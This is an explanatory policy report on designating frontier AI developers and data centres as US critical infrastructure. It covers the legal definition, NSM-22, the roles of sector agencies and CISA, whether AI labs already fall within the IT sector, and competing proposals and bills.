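# Designating frontier AI as US critical infrastructure: what it would change and who wants it

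## What does it mean to be critical infrastructure in the United States?

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose loss would seriously harm the country's security, its economy, or public health and safety. Examples include power grids, water systems, hospitals and banks. Private companies own much of this infrastructure. The federal government sorts it into 16 sectors, none of them dedicated to artificial intelligence (AI). Each sector has one or more lead agencies that help owners manage risk.

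Designation is a formal federal decision that an industry is a critical infrastructure sector or a recognised part of one (a subsector). It is mainly an administrative act that determines which agency deals with the industry and gives the industry a claim on federal attention. Designation alone does not require a company to secure or report anything. Those duties come from separate statutes, but some of these statutes refer to the sectors, so designation can have legal consequences.

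### The statutory definition

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Under 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), the term covers any system or asset, "physical or virtual", that is "so vital to the United States" that its "incapacity or destruction" would do "debilitating" harm to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The words "physical or virtual" cover software, data and networks as well as plants and pipelines. "So vital to the United States" requires national importance, so a factory whose closure would ruin only one town does not qualify. Under "incapacity or destruction", an official has to consider what would happen if the system or asset stopped working, but not how likely an attack is. "Debilitating" is the hardest word to apply, because Congress set no numerical threshold for it.

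Officials have struggled to turn this wording into a list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing by Congress's non-partisan research staff, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began by asking states to nominate assets. Its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Congress ordered better controls in 2007, and DHS later assessed nominations against thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and effects on national security. The stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, but officials and companies told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the results were of little use.

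Auburn (2025) argues in an issue brief that thirty years of broadening the term "critical infrastructure" have made it less useful for setting priorities. Anyone proposing a seventeenth sector has to answer that objection.

### From PPD-21 to NSM-22

Presidents set the list of critical infrastructure sectors. George W. Bush's administration first formalised the sectors in a 2003 directive that focused on protecting assets from attack. In February 2013 President Obama replaced it with Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21), which shifted the focus to resilience, the ability to keep essential services running through storms, accidents and equipment failures as well as terrorism.

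President Biden replaced PPD-21 on April 30, 2024 with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), or NSM-22. Its 16 sectors are energy; dams; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; water and wastewater systems; food and agriculture; healthcare and public health; emergency services; financial services; communications; information technology; transportation systems; chemicals; critical manufacturing; the defence industrial base; commercial facilities; and government services and facilities.

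The larger change was in how the government dealt with industry. Since the Clinton administration, federal policy had relied on voluntary partnership and tried to avoid compulsion. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) describes NSM-22 as a move away from that approach. President Biden directed agencies to use their existing regulatory powers, along with grants and procurement rules, to push owners towards minimum security standards. He also ordered a non-public list of systemically important entities, the organisations whose failure would do national harm, so that federal help could go to them first.

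NSM-22 is separate from the memorandum on AI that President Biden issued in October 2024, though both are national security memoranda from that year.

### Who does what

The President sets the policy and decides which sectors are on the list. The Secretary of Homeland Security coordinates the national effort, advises the President on sectors, and must send the President a national risk management plan every two years.

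The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created inside DHS in 2018, does much of the daily coordination. In NSM-22 the White House named CISA's director the National Coordinator for critical infrastructure. In that role CISA studies risks that span several sectors, such as a failure in one that would spread to others, and keeps the list of systemically important entities. It also offers services directly to owners, including vulnerability scanning, threat tracking and visits from security advisers. These services are mostly free and voluntary.

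Each sector also has a sector risk management agency, which leads the federal government's work with that industry and is its everyday contact. The Department of Energy fills this role for energy, the Treasury for financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. DHS leads or co-leads ten of the sixteen sectors, including information technology and communications. Each agency assesses its sector's risks every two years, passes on intelligence about threats, arranges technical help and works out what minimum security requirements the sector needs. Other agencies work across sectors. The FBI, for example, leads the response to the attackers after a serious cyberattack, and the intelligence agencies supply warnings.

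How well this works depends on the agency and its budget. Officials at the sector agencies told the Government Accountability Office in 2023 that they had little or no dedicated funding for the role, and that voluntary participation by companies made it hard to identify a sector's security problems. The auditors found that only the Environmental Protection Agency had procedures for tracking whether its efforts had any effect.

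CISA lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, in the first months of President Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, and departures continued through 2025. By late November 2026 the White House reported more than 200 new staff in critical roles and expected over 400 more. The administration had also asked Congress to cut the account that funds CISA's work as a sector agency from about $99.7 million to $37.5 million for fiscal 2026. A new sector under CISA would therefore have to wait for attention from an agency that is still rebuilding its staff.

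### How a sector comes into being

Under NSM-22, CISA assesses whether the current sectors and lead agencies still make sense. The Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the sector agencies, then recommends changes to sectors, subsectors and their lead agencies to the President, who decides. The text is slightly unclear, because in one passage the Secretary is also to "approve changes" to sectors. Because the list of sectors is in a presidential memorandum, the safer reading is that a new sector needs the President's agreement.

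Congress put part of this procedure into statute through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, set the duties of sector agencies in law and required DHS to review the sector designations. In its November 2021 report, DHS recommended recurring assessments of the sector structure and raised space and the bioeconomy as possible new sectors, without formally recommending either. President Biden endorsed the report, but NSM-22, which he issued two and a half years after the report, added neither and kept the number of sectors at 16. There is also a four-part test for candidate sectors, which a later section applies to AI.

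Congress could skip the procedure and create a sector by statute. Members introduced bills to do this for space systems in two successive Congresses, but space still has no sector. A statutory sector would be more durable than a presidential one, because a later president could not remove it by signing a new memorandum.

The division of power comes out roughly as follows.

| Step | Who can take it |
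|---|---|
| Add a sector or subsector and name its lead agency | The President by directive, or Congress by statute |
| Amend or withdraw NSM-22 | The President alone |
| Put particular organisations first in line for federal help | CISA, with the sector agencies |
| Impose binding security rules on companies | An agency that already has the statutory power; otherwise Congress must grant it |
| Pay for new programmes and staff | Congress |

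A presidential memorandum can direct how federal officials use their existing authority, but it cannot create new authority over private firms. In NSM-22, President Biden therefore instructed the sector agencies to draft proposals for Congress where existing powers were too weak to enforce minimum requirements.

### Where duties on companies come from

A sector can lose mandatory security duties and still be designated critical infrastructure, as the chemical industry did. For years CISA ran a mandatory programme to keep terrorists from exploiting chemical facilities, but the law behind it lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the law, but the Senate did not act. After that, CISA could only encourage the plants to keep up their defences. Chemicals remained a critical infrastructure sector, and President Biden listed them again in NSM-22 nine months after the lapse.

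Pipelines, by contrast, moved from voluntary standards to binding rules. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), another part of DHS, had held legal power over pipeline operators since the early 2000s but for many years preferred not to impose requirements. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. The TSA then issued binding directives that required operators to report cyber incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and hand over the results of risk assessments. The industry's designation had not changed, but the agency was now willing to use a power that Congress had already given it.

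The label still matters in law when a rule refers to it. In March 2020 CISA published guidelines on which workers were essential to critical infrastructure during the COVID-19 pandemic. CISA regarded the guidelines as advisory, but some states incorporated them by reference into their closure orders, which gave them legal force in those states. Similarly, the reporting rule that CISA proposed under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) refers to the critical infrastructure sectors in defining which companies it covers.

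Not all laws on critical infrastructure use the sector list. Federal sentencing guidelines allow heavier penalties for computer crimes that disrupt critical infrastructure, under a separate definition that judges apply case by case. The Secretary of Energy can issue emergency orders to protect critical parts of the electric grid, under yet another definition. Checking any claim that designation would bring a particular burden or benefit therefore means finding the relevant statute and seeing whether it uses the 2001 definition, the sector list, or its own wording.

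### NSM-22 in December 2026

NSM-22 still appears to be in force, but its standing is less secure than it was. On March 18, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which called for state and local governments to take on more responsibility for preparedness. It gave the National Security Advisor 180 days, until September 14, 2025, to review NSM-22 and related directives and recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether the President had received the recommendations, and it found no public copy of the new resilience strategy or the national risk register that the order also required.

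The outcome of the review is still not public, and no replacement for NSM-22 had come to light by early December 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* reports that a June 2026 memorandum on the security of military and intelligence systems rescinded two older directives, National Security Directive 42 and National Security Memorandum 8. The article does not mention NSM-22. In late November the White House said it would reorganise its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, a wire report on that announcement, covers hiring and several new programmes but no new directive on critical infrastructure.

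This leaves the 16 sectors in place for now, but anyone who asks for an AI sector is asking an administration that has been reconsidering the whole framework. The Congressional Research Service pointed out when NSM-22 was new that a later administration can modify or rescind it without going to Congress.

### Frontier AI developers and model weights

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights make up the trained model and are stored as computer files, so a thief who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without paying to train it. Much of the argument for designation is therefore about protecting developers from foreign states. But such a theft would leave the developer's own copy working,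 so it does not fit easily within a definition based on incapacity or destruction.

The federal government already groups these companies with infrastructure operators when it discusses cyber defence, but it does not appear to treat them as the same thing. The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) quotes a government statement of December 2, 2026 that names AI developers, cloud providers and chip makers as parts of one ecosystem, then adds "our critical infrastructure providers" as a separate group. The wording of a press statement does not determine legal status, and some companies in the first group may well already belong to the information technology sector.

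## Are frontier AI developers already inside a designated sector?

Most frontier AI developers are probably already in the Information Technology (IT) sector, which includes companies that make software or provide online services, since they do both. But this conclusion rests on old and general descriptions of the sector, because the government does not publish a list of the companies in each sector, and the IT industry's own definition does not mention AI.

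SC Media's column *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* points out that the government has not designated AI as critical infrastructure. AI companies may still fall within one of the 16 existing sectors. If they do, a new AI sector would mostly move them from a broad group to a narrower one.

### How a company comes to be in a sector

Companies work out for themselves whether they are in a critical infrastructure sector, rather than applying to join one. CISA explained how in April 2024, when it proposed the CIRCIA reporting rule. CIRCIA covers only entities "in a critical infrastructure sector", so CISA had to decide which entities those were. The law refers to President Obama's directive PPD-21, which lists the 16 sectors but does not define who belongs to each.

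Officials and industry representatives jointly wrote a sector-specific plan for each sector, including a profile of the kinds of organisation in it. In its proposed rule (available on GovInfo), CISA advised companies to compare their business with the profile in the most relevant plan and to contact the agency if they were still unsure.

The profiles are very broad. The food and agriculture plan counts more than 935,000 restaurants and other food service establishments, and the commercial facilities plan counts nearly 1,400 casinos and associated resorts. Hardly any of these would meet the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure on its own. CISA accepted this, saying that a company can be in a sector without owning any critical infrastructure and that the overwhelming majority of organisations are in at least one sector. AI developers have little in common with CISA's examples of organisations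 that are generally outside every sector: advertising firms, law firms, political parties, graphic design firms, think tanks and public interest groups.

The plans are also old. The sectors were due to update them every four years, but none had by April 2024. The IT plan dates from 2016, and CISA's *Information Technology Sector* web page still links to it. The basic description of the sector goes back to at least May 2009, when an archived DHS page, *Information Technology Sector-Specific Plan*, described the sector as "virtual and distributed functions" that produce hardware, software, and IT systems and services.

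Lawyers who advise companies on the reporting rule find the boundaries hard to draw. Paul, Weiss (2024), a law firm, called the definition of covered entities "far from straightforward". Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, in September 2026 blamed inconsistent definitions and overlapping sectors. They noted that some sectors include any organisation "involved with" a function, while others cover only those that own or operate infrastructure. The law firm Wiley, also writing on Mondaq that month, attributed the difficulty to the plans, many of which date from 2015 and were not written to define sectors for regulation. Wiley added that some companies would fall into several sectors.

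### What the IT sector covers

In CISA's *Information Technology Sector-Specific Plan* (2016), which DHS and the industry wrote before CISA existed, the sector consists of functions rather than a fixed set of physical assets. There are six:

- providing IT products and services;
- managing incidents;
- running the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use;
- managing digital identity and trust;
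- providing content, information and communications services over the internet;
- providing internet routing, access and connections.

Building an AI model fits under IT products and services. The plan covers such products from research and development through distribution, upgrades and maintenance. Training a model is research and development that ends in a software product. Serving the model to customers, through a chatbot or by letting other companies' programs send it requests, is an online service.

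The *Operating Charter of the Information Technology Sector Coordinating Council* (2023) gives a more recent definition of the sector, which includes software companies, IT services providers and cloud service providers. The council is the industry body that works with the government on the sector's security. The 2016 plan's list of council members had no separate category for cloud providers, so the council had updated its categories by December 2023. It did not add AI developers, but the charter's list is open-ended ("including but not limited to"), and "software companies" is wide enough to cover them.

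The broader reading is more convincing than a narrower one, on which an AI laboratory sells an IT product but performs none of the sector's critical functions. The case for the narrower reading is that the 2016 plan ties all six functions to maintaining or restoring networks such as the internet, and restoring a network does not require a language model. But the same argument would exclude many ordinary software companies, which the plan and the charter both include.

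Former officials still talk about coverage as something in the future. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, said in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that frontier models will one day be covered, through either a new sector or existing ones such as IT and telecommunications. Bob Kolasky, former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually. Both seem to mean a deliberate decision that these models or companies are critical, a stricter standard than matching a profile in a plan. Hayden also said that under ANCHOR-CI, the council system DHS created in July 2026, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors.

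Even if developers are inside the IT sector, the sector's 2016 plan offers them little. Its list of technology trends includes cloud computing, smartphones, wearable devices and 3-D printing, but not AI. The main risks it identifies are products that an attacker has tampered with, failures of internet services, and loss of the ability to detect incidents. They do not include theft of a company's software, which is behind much of the concern about model weights.

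### Communications and the Defense Industrial Base

The communications sector is a poor fit. It consists of wireless, broadcast, satellite, wireline and cable operators, and an AI developer sends its models' answers over their networks as a customer. A technology group that owned cables or satellites could be in the sector for that part of its business. The lawyers on Mondaq also note that some services could count as either IT or communications.

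The Defense Industrial Base covers companies that develop and supply equipment and services for the US military, so a developer's place in it depends on its customers and can change quickly. For example, the military was using tools based on Anthropic's AI model, Claude, when it got into a dispute with the company over the limits Anthropic placed on how the tools could be used. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

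It is debatable whether selling the military a general-purpose model makes the seller a defence company. The question matters somewhat in practice because, according to Wiley, cleared defence contractors (those permitted to handle classified material) must already report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours.

### Four kinds of company

Stand-alone AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic fit the IT sector as software companies and providers of online services. The fit is fairly firm for any laboratory that sells access to its models. It is weaker for one that trains models but has not yet released any, because the IT council's charter requires "significant business activity" from its members, though the 2016 plan does include research and development. A laboratory with military contracts may also be in the Defense Industrial Base. Belonging to either sector does not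 determine whether a laboratory's models are critical infrastructure under the 2001 definition.

**A cloud company that also trains frontier models**, such as Google, has the firmest place in the IT sector of the four, because the charter names cloud service providers. Its model-training business is probably in the sector too. In the proposed reporting rule, CISA interpreted "entity" as an organisation with its own legal standing, rather than a system or a building, so a research team inside a cloud company is part of an entity already in the sector. A laboratory that the parent set up as a separate company might have to qualify through its own work, as a stand-alone laboratory would.

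An operator that only runs AI data centres is the hardest case to classify, and lawyers writing on Mondaq call it a "data center dilemma". An executive order of July 2025 identified AI data centres as essential to national security but did not place them in a sector. CISA's proposed reporting rule mentions data centres only in its definition of a managed service provider, a company that runs IT systems for others. The lawyers think data centres may fall within the IT and critical manufacturing sectors. They also note that a House committee hearing in April 2026 grouped data centres with telecommunications and space systems, as if they might be critical infrastructure in their own right.

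Whether a data center operator fits the IT sector depends largely on what it sells. An operator that rents out computing power is in effect a cloud provider and fits the sector well, but one that leases a building with power and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines is closer to a commercial landlord. A developer that depends on such a landlord could be in the IT sector while the building that houses its models has no clear sector.

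**A chip designer** also fits fairly firmly in the IT sector. The charter refers to hardware manufacturers, but in practice the sector's bodies also admit companies that design chips and pay others to make them. Arm and Qualcomm, both mainly designers, are on the council, and the semiconductor group at IT-ISAC, the sector's centre for sharing threat information, is open to member companies that "design or manufacture" chips. A company with its own factories could also claim a place in critical manufacturing.

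### The DHS framework of November 2024

Federal officials have often put AI developers and critical infrastructure companies in separate groups. The most detailed example is DHS's November 2024 voluntary framework on AI in critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework assigns responsibilities to five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, critical infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector.

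SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS unveils new framework for the safe and secure deployment of AI* reported that DHS asked developers to build in security from the design stage, test models for dangerous capabilities, and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to critical infrastructure. DHS asked infrastructure owners and operators to deploy AI securely, monitor its performance, and share the results with developers. Under this framework, developers are suppliers to critical infrastructure.

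The fact that DHS put developers in a separate group is weak evidence that it thought they were outside the 16 sectors. It also put cloud providers in a separate group, and they are in the IT sector by the sector council's own definition. The five groups describe what an organisation does with AI, and one company can belong to several.

More recent federal statements have the same ambiguity. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* describes a body set up in July 2026 to bring AI developers together with "essential services providers". In a December 2026 statement that The Blaze quoted, the government also counted technology among the vital industries most at risk.

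The framework came out of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee that DHS Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas set up at President Biden's direction. The board first met in May 2024, and its members included the heads of technology and infrastructure companies, as well as academics and people from civil society. It appears to have ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it and DHS ended the memberships of its advisory committees. There is no public sign that the board has met since.

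### Have developers joined the sector's own bodies?

Joining the IT council is voluntary, so a company can be in the sector without being a member. Existing members vote on each applicant after considering its commitment to security and its ability to maintain trusted relationships.

A May 2025 copy of the membership list on CISA's *Information Technology Sector* page for the councils does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI or Nvidia. It includes Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, whose parent groups train large models, and SambaNova, which makes AI chips. Google may have a seat indirectly through Mandiant, a listed member and security company that it bought in 2022. Under the charter, a company and its subsidiary cannot both be members.

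Another copy of the list, CISA's *Information Technology Sector Coordination Council* from September 2025, also includes no stand-alone frontier laboratory. FireEye is still on it, though the company renamed itself Mandiant in 2021. CISA's lists may therefore be years out of date, and a developer's absence from them does not prove much.

Some developers are represented on the IT council through a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, which holds a seat. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) names Google, OpenAI and Nvidia among the association's members. Anthropic broke with the association in September 2026 over AI chip policy, so it may no longer be represented on the council that way.

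There is even less sign of developers at IT-ISAC, the non-profit centre where companies exchange warnings about cyber threats. No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has joined at any level, although membership is open to IT companies and any others that rely on IT for their core business, according to IT-ISAC's *Membership Brochure*. The top-tier members, which make up its board, include IBM, Intel, AT&T and the food company Cargill.

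OpenAI does work with a different centre, which serves state and local governments. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI to explore using AI to improve those governments' cyber defences. The pilot does not show that OpenAI shares warnings with other AI companies. The White House ordered a separate information-sharing centre for AI in 2025, but in February 2026 a CISA official said that talks were still going on and that he knew of no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

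## What has been proposed for AI?

The broadest proposal comes from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its August 2026 report, *The Invisible Backbone*, calls on the President to create a sector for the whole AI industry, from chip factories to the laboratories that train models. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposes a sector for AI data centres only. A House subcommittee discussed a data centre sector in April 2026, but there is no public sign of a bill to create a separate sector for AI or data centres.

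Two other options would use the existing sectors. The President could recognise AI as a subsector of information technology (IT), or CISA could add AI companies to a sector one by one. The choice matters most for a laboratory that rents all its computing power, because a data centre sector would cover the company it rents from but not the laboratory.

### A sector for the whole AI industry

Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, define the AI sector as the organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose "primary purpose" is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. They divide it into four parts:

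- model development and software, including training, model weights, and the tools for testing models and controlling their behaviour;
- computing infrastructure, meaning data centres and the hardware in them;
- hardware design and manufacturing, including chip design, fabrication plants and the chip supply chain;
- operations and delivery, meaning the platforms that serve models to customers.

Power, water and communications would stay in their own sectors, except for infrastructure that companies build specifically for AI computing. The AI sector would include on-site power generation at AI data centres and the fibre links between those centres. A power plant on a data centre campus might have two lead agencies, one for energy and one for AI.

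The "primary purpose" test is easy to apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, but harder to apply to Google and Microsoft, whose main businesses are older than their frontier models. Their AI facilities and research teams would probably be included, rather than the whole companies. Kelly and Maksimov leave some decisions about who is included for later. They want CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to classify AI systems by how advanced they are, what they are for, which sector uses them, and how much they could affect health, safety and security. The government would then use the results to decide which organisations belong in the proposed sector.

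President Trump would create the sector through a national security memorandum. It would name a lead agency for AI, add AI to the national risk management plan, and have the agency work with companies on security standards for every part of the industry. The agency would also bring AI companies together with the sectors they depend on and identify the systemically important entities among them. Intelligence agencies would assess the risks to AI and share what they legally could with companies.

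Under NSM-22, the government already does most of this for other sectors. Kelly and Maksimov would go further by having the lead agency coordinate financing, faster permits and the use of existing powers such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry to meet national defence needs. The agency mainly responsible for protecting the AI industry would then also help expand it.

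They also expect the memorandum to bring the sector under CIRCIA's reporting rules, which depends on how CISA words the final rule.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has two main requests for Congress. The first is to direct CISA to set up a task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres, and to develop "enforceable" security standards with AI companies. The second is to fund the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to give grants for the technology needed to meet those standards. The audit is narrower than the proposed sector because it would not examine the offices and internal networks of AI laboratories. The proposal includes model weights among the sector's assets, and laboratory staff may have access to them.

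The September 2026 column in SC Media argues for designation but against using it as a "regulatory hammer". It proposes giving AI companies more resources and setting flexible expectations for how quickly they recover from an attack, in line with NIST's voluntary risk framework and the DHS framework of November 2024. This approach is hard to reconcile with enforceable standards, so supporters of designation may want quite different things from it.

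### A sector for data centres only

The American Security Project, a think tank, is mainly concerned with "continuity of compute", its term for keeping AI data centres running through power cuts, cyberattacks and physical attacks. It wants President Trump to amend or replace NSM-22 to make these data centres the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. The sector would include only the largest and most strategic facilities, those that meet the threshold in Executive Order 14318, the President's July 2025 order on data centres.

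CISA and NIST would publish minimum cybersecurity standards for these facilities, which would vary with the sensitivity of a facility's work, its size, and the importance of the power and water supplies it shares with others. An agency can impose minimum requirements only where Congress has given it the power, though the American Security Project writes as if NSM-22 already gave each lead agency that authority.

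Data centres also depend on water and power, sectors that CISA does not lead. The think tank therefore proposes a permanent coordination group under CISA, with the Environmental Protection Agency for water and the Department of Energy for power. The agencies would have to map how the sectors depend on one another and simulate attacks in joint exercises. As an example of the danger, the think tank cites Chinese state-linked hackers who spent ten months inside a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that supplies electricity and drinking water. The paper does not claim that the hackers disrupted a data centre.

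The American Security Project suggests that Congress pass H.R. 5927, the Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act, as an alternative to a presidential memorandum. The bill would extend Defense Production Act authority to designated AI infrastructure projects. This is a poor substitute for a critical infrastructure sector. The think tank says the bill would help get projects built, but doesn't mention a lead agency for their security.

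Congress has also focused on data centres. The House Committee on Homeland Security said in *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Combating Cyber Threats to Telecom Networks* (2026) that it would examine whether DHS had the powers, resources and sector structure to defend communications and IT systems. At the hearing on April 29, subcommittee chairman Andy Ogles complained that the current framework did not make clear which agency was responsible for data centres. Iranian drones had struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf the month before. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 percent of the data centre market, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*.

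Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, suggested putting data centres and cloud providers in one sector because the same companies often own both. In his written testimony, Montgomery (2026) described data centres as components of the communications and IT sectors, so his proposal would move them out of those sectors. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade association, saw a benefit in giving data centres their own coordinating council.

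Reports differ on how far the witnesses agreed. MeriTalk reported in *Data centers satellites could gain critical infrastructure label* that all of them supported copying the United Kingdom, which treats data centres, space and telecommunications as separate sectors. CyberScoop reported that Scott Algeier, who runs IT-ISAC, took no position on a separate designation. Algeier told the subcommittee that IT-ISAC already had a special interest group for data centre providers and that these providers were "integrated already" into discussions of critical infrastructure. His comments fit CyberScoop's account better and suggest that he saw no urgent need for a new sector.

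In May 2026, ClearanceJobs quoted a security company employee who welcomed a "move by Congress to designate" data centres, although the subcommittee had only heard testimony. Others quoted in the article were more interested in what designation would bring. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, wanted clear responsibility and a response plan for incidents too large for one company. Matt Wyckhouse, head of the security company Finite State, wanted operators to be able to prove what technology was in their buildings, where it came from and whether it had known weaknesses.

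### Using the existing sectors

Recognising AI as a subsector of IT would still need the President's agreement, because NSM-22 sets the same procedure for sectors and subsectors. But DHS already leads the IT sector, mostly through CISA, so the President would not have to choose a new lead agency. No organisation appears to have published a full proposal for this option.

Several bills would strengthen the existing sectors, and an AI subsector could benefit from them. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the SECURE IT Act, which Ogles introduced in November 2026. The bill would write DHS's role as lead agency for IT into law, with CISA carrying it out, so a president could no longer give that role to another department by memorandum. It would not add an AI sector, although Ogles had questioned the existing structure seven months earlier.

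In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill that would require CISA to update the plans for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors within a year and reassess them every two years. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026), he was concerned that AI would help attackers disrupt essential services. But officials could also add AI developers to the IT sector's plan, which dates from 2016, when they update it.

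The best model for this approach comes from biotechnology. Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes two bills that their sponsors announced in September 2026. The first would give DHS 45 days to produce and carry out a work plan for protecting the industry as critical infrastructure "without adding a new sector". DHS would identify the companies, tell them which existing sectors covered them, get them represented on the coordinating councils, and update its strategic plans by September 30, 2027. Within two years of that update, it would check for gaps. A similar bill for AI would address much of the uncertainty about whether AI laboratories are in the IT sector and who represents them there.

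The second biotechnology bill would require DHS to treat genetic data systems as critical infrastructure. Congress could do the same for model weights, whatever it decided about the rest of the AI industry.

The quickest option is for CISA's director to add individual companies to an existing sector, which the former DHS official Matt Hayden says ANCHOR-CI allows. CISA could also put a laboratory already in the IT sector on its non-public list of systemically important entities, without changing the sectors. Outsiders would then struggle to tell which AI companies were on the list or why. Bob Kolasky, the former CISA official, told CyberScoop it was still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI would improve on the system it replaced.

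CISA could list companies before or after the President created an AI sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants both.

### Laboratories that rent their computers

Some AI laboratories control their models' weights but train and run the models in buildings and on hardware owned by cloud companies. The options differ greatly in how they treat these laboratories.

| Option | Who proposes it | Would it reach a laboratory that rents all its computing power? | Would model weights be among the protected assets? |
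|---|---|---|---|
| New AI sector | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Yes, as a model developer | Yes, by name |
| AI subsector of IT | No full proposal | Yes, if the definition includes model development | Only if the definition includes them |
| Data centres only | American Security Project; Montgomery would add cloud providers | No, only the owner of the facility or the cloud provider | Indirectly, while they are stored in a covered facility |
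| Individual companies | Hayden describes the power; Kolasky expects officials to designate AI companies | Yes, if CISA lists it | Not by name, though CISA could help the company protect them |

A data centre sector would give the laboratory some protection, because better guards, staff checks and network security at the facility would make it harder to steal weights stored there. But a thief who used a laboratory employee's password to download the weights might not need to break into the data centre. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 study by RAND, a research organisation, that identified 38 ways to attack model weights, so securing the building would leave many of them possible.

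Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In a distillation attack, they send the model many questions and train their own model on the answers. The attack doesn't disrupt the data centre, and the laboratory is usually better placed than the data centre's operator to notice suspicious customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation treats distillation as a threat to its proposed sector, whereas the American Security Project focuses on keeping facilities running.

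Congress has shown some interest in model weights but has not proposed designating them as critical infrastructure. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, provides in its cybersecurity title for a report on the security of model weights, data centres and open source software.

### Which agency would lead?

CISA has the most support as lead agency among people who want a new sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation does not name a lead agency in its published text, but CyberScoop reported that the group wanted CISA. Maksimov argued for CISA in an interview, citing its legal mission, its experience with eight other sectors, and its work on security problems that affect several industries at once. She thinks AI will spread so widely through finance, energy and government that its lead agency must already be able to coordinate all the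 departments involved.

Staffing is the main weakness in this case, since CISA is still replacing the people it lost in 2025. Several members of Congress want to expand its AI expertise. One of the November House bills would have CISA run a pilot programme to bring in specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies. Another bill, from October 2026, would give CISA a year to set up a team to coordinate federal work on AI security (MeriTalk, *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*). Kolasky thinks CISA is well placed to lead but warned against telling a new AI sector to "function like the other 16 sectors", because those sectors work in very different ways.

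The Commerce Department is the strongest rival for the role of lead agency. It includes NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and even Americans for Responsible Innovation wants both to work with CISA on its plan. Some members of Congress would go further and put Commerce first. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes an October 2026 bill under which NIST would develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation attacks. NIST would also set up a roundtable of AI companies and infrastructure owners on using AI for cyber defence. The bill would give Commerce some of the work a lead agency does with its sector.

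The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, 2026, would give Commerce regulatory power as well. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Commerce would write the rules for powerful models, and developers would have to let the National Security Agency (NSA) review those models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on the developer following its recommendations. A developer in a CISA-led sector would have to deal with Commerce and the NSA too. By contrast, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 makes government access voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing.

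DHS could also gain a much tougher role than it has with most sectors. A bipartisan bill from July would let it order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm" (Varona, 2026, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Developers might be less open with a department that had this power, even if CISA's own services stayed voluntary.

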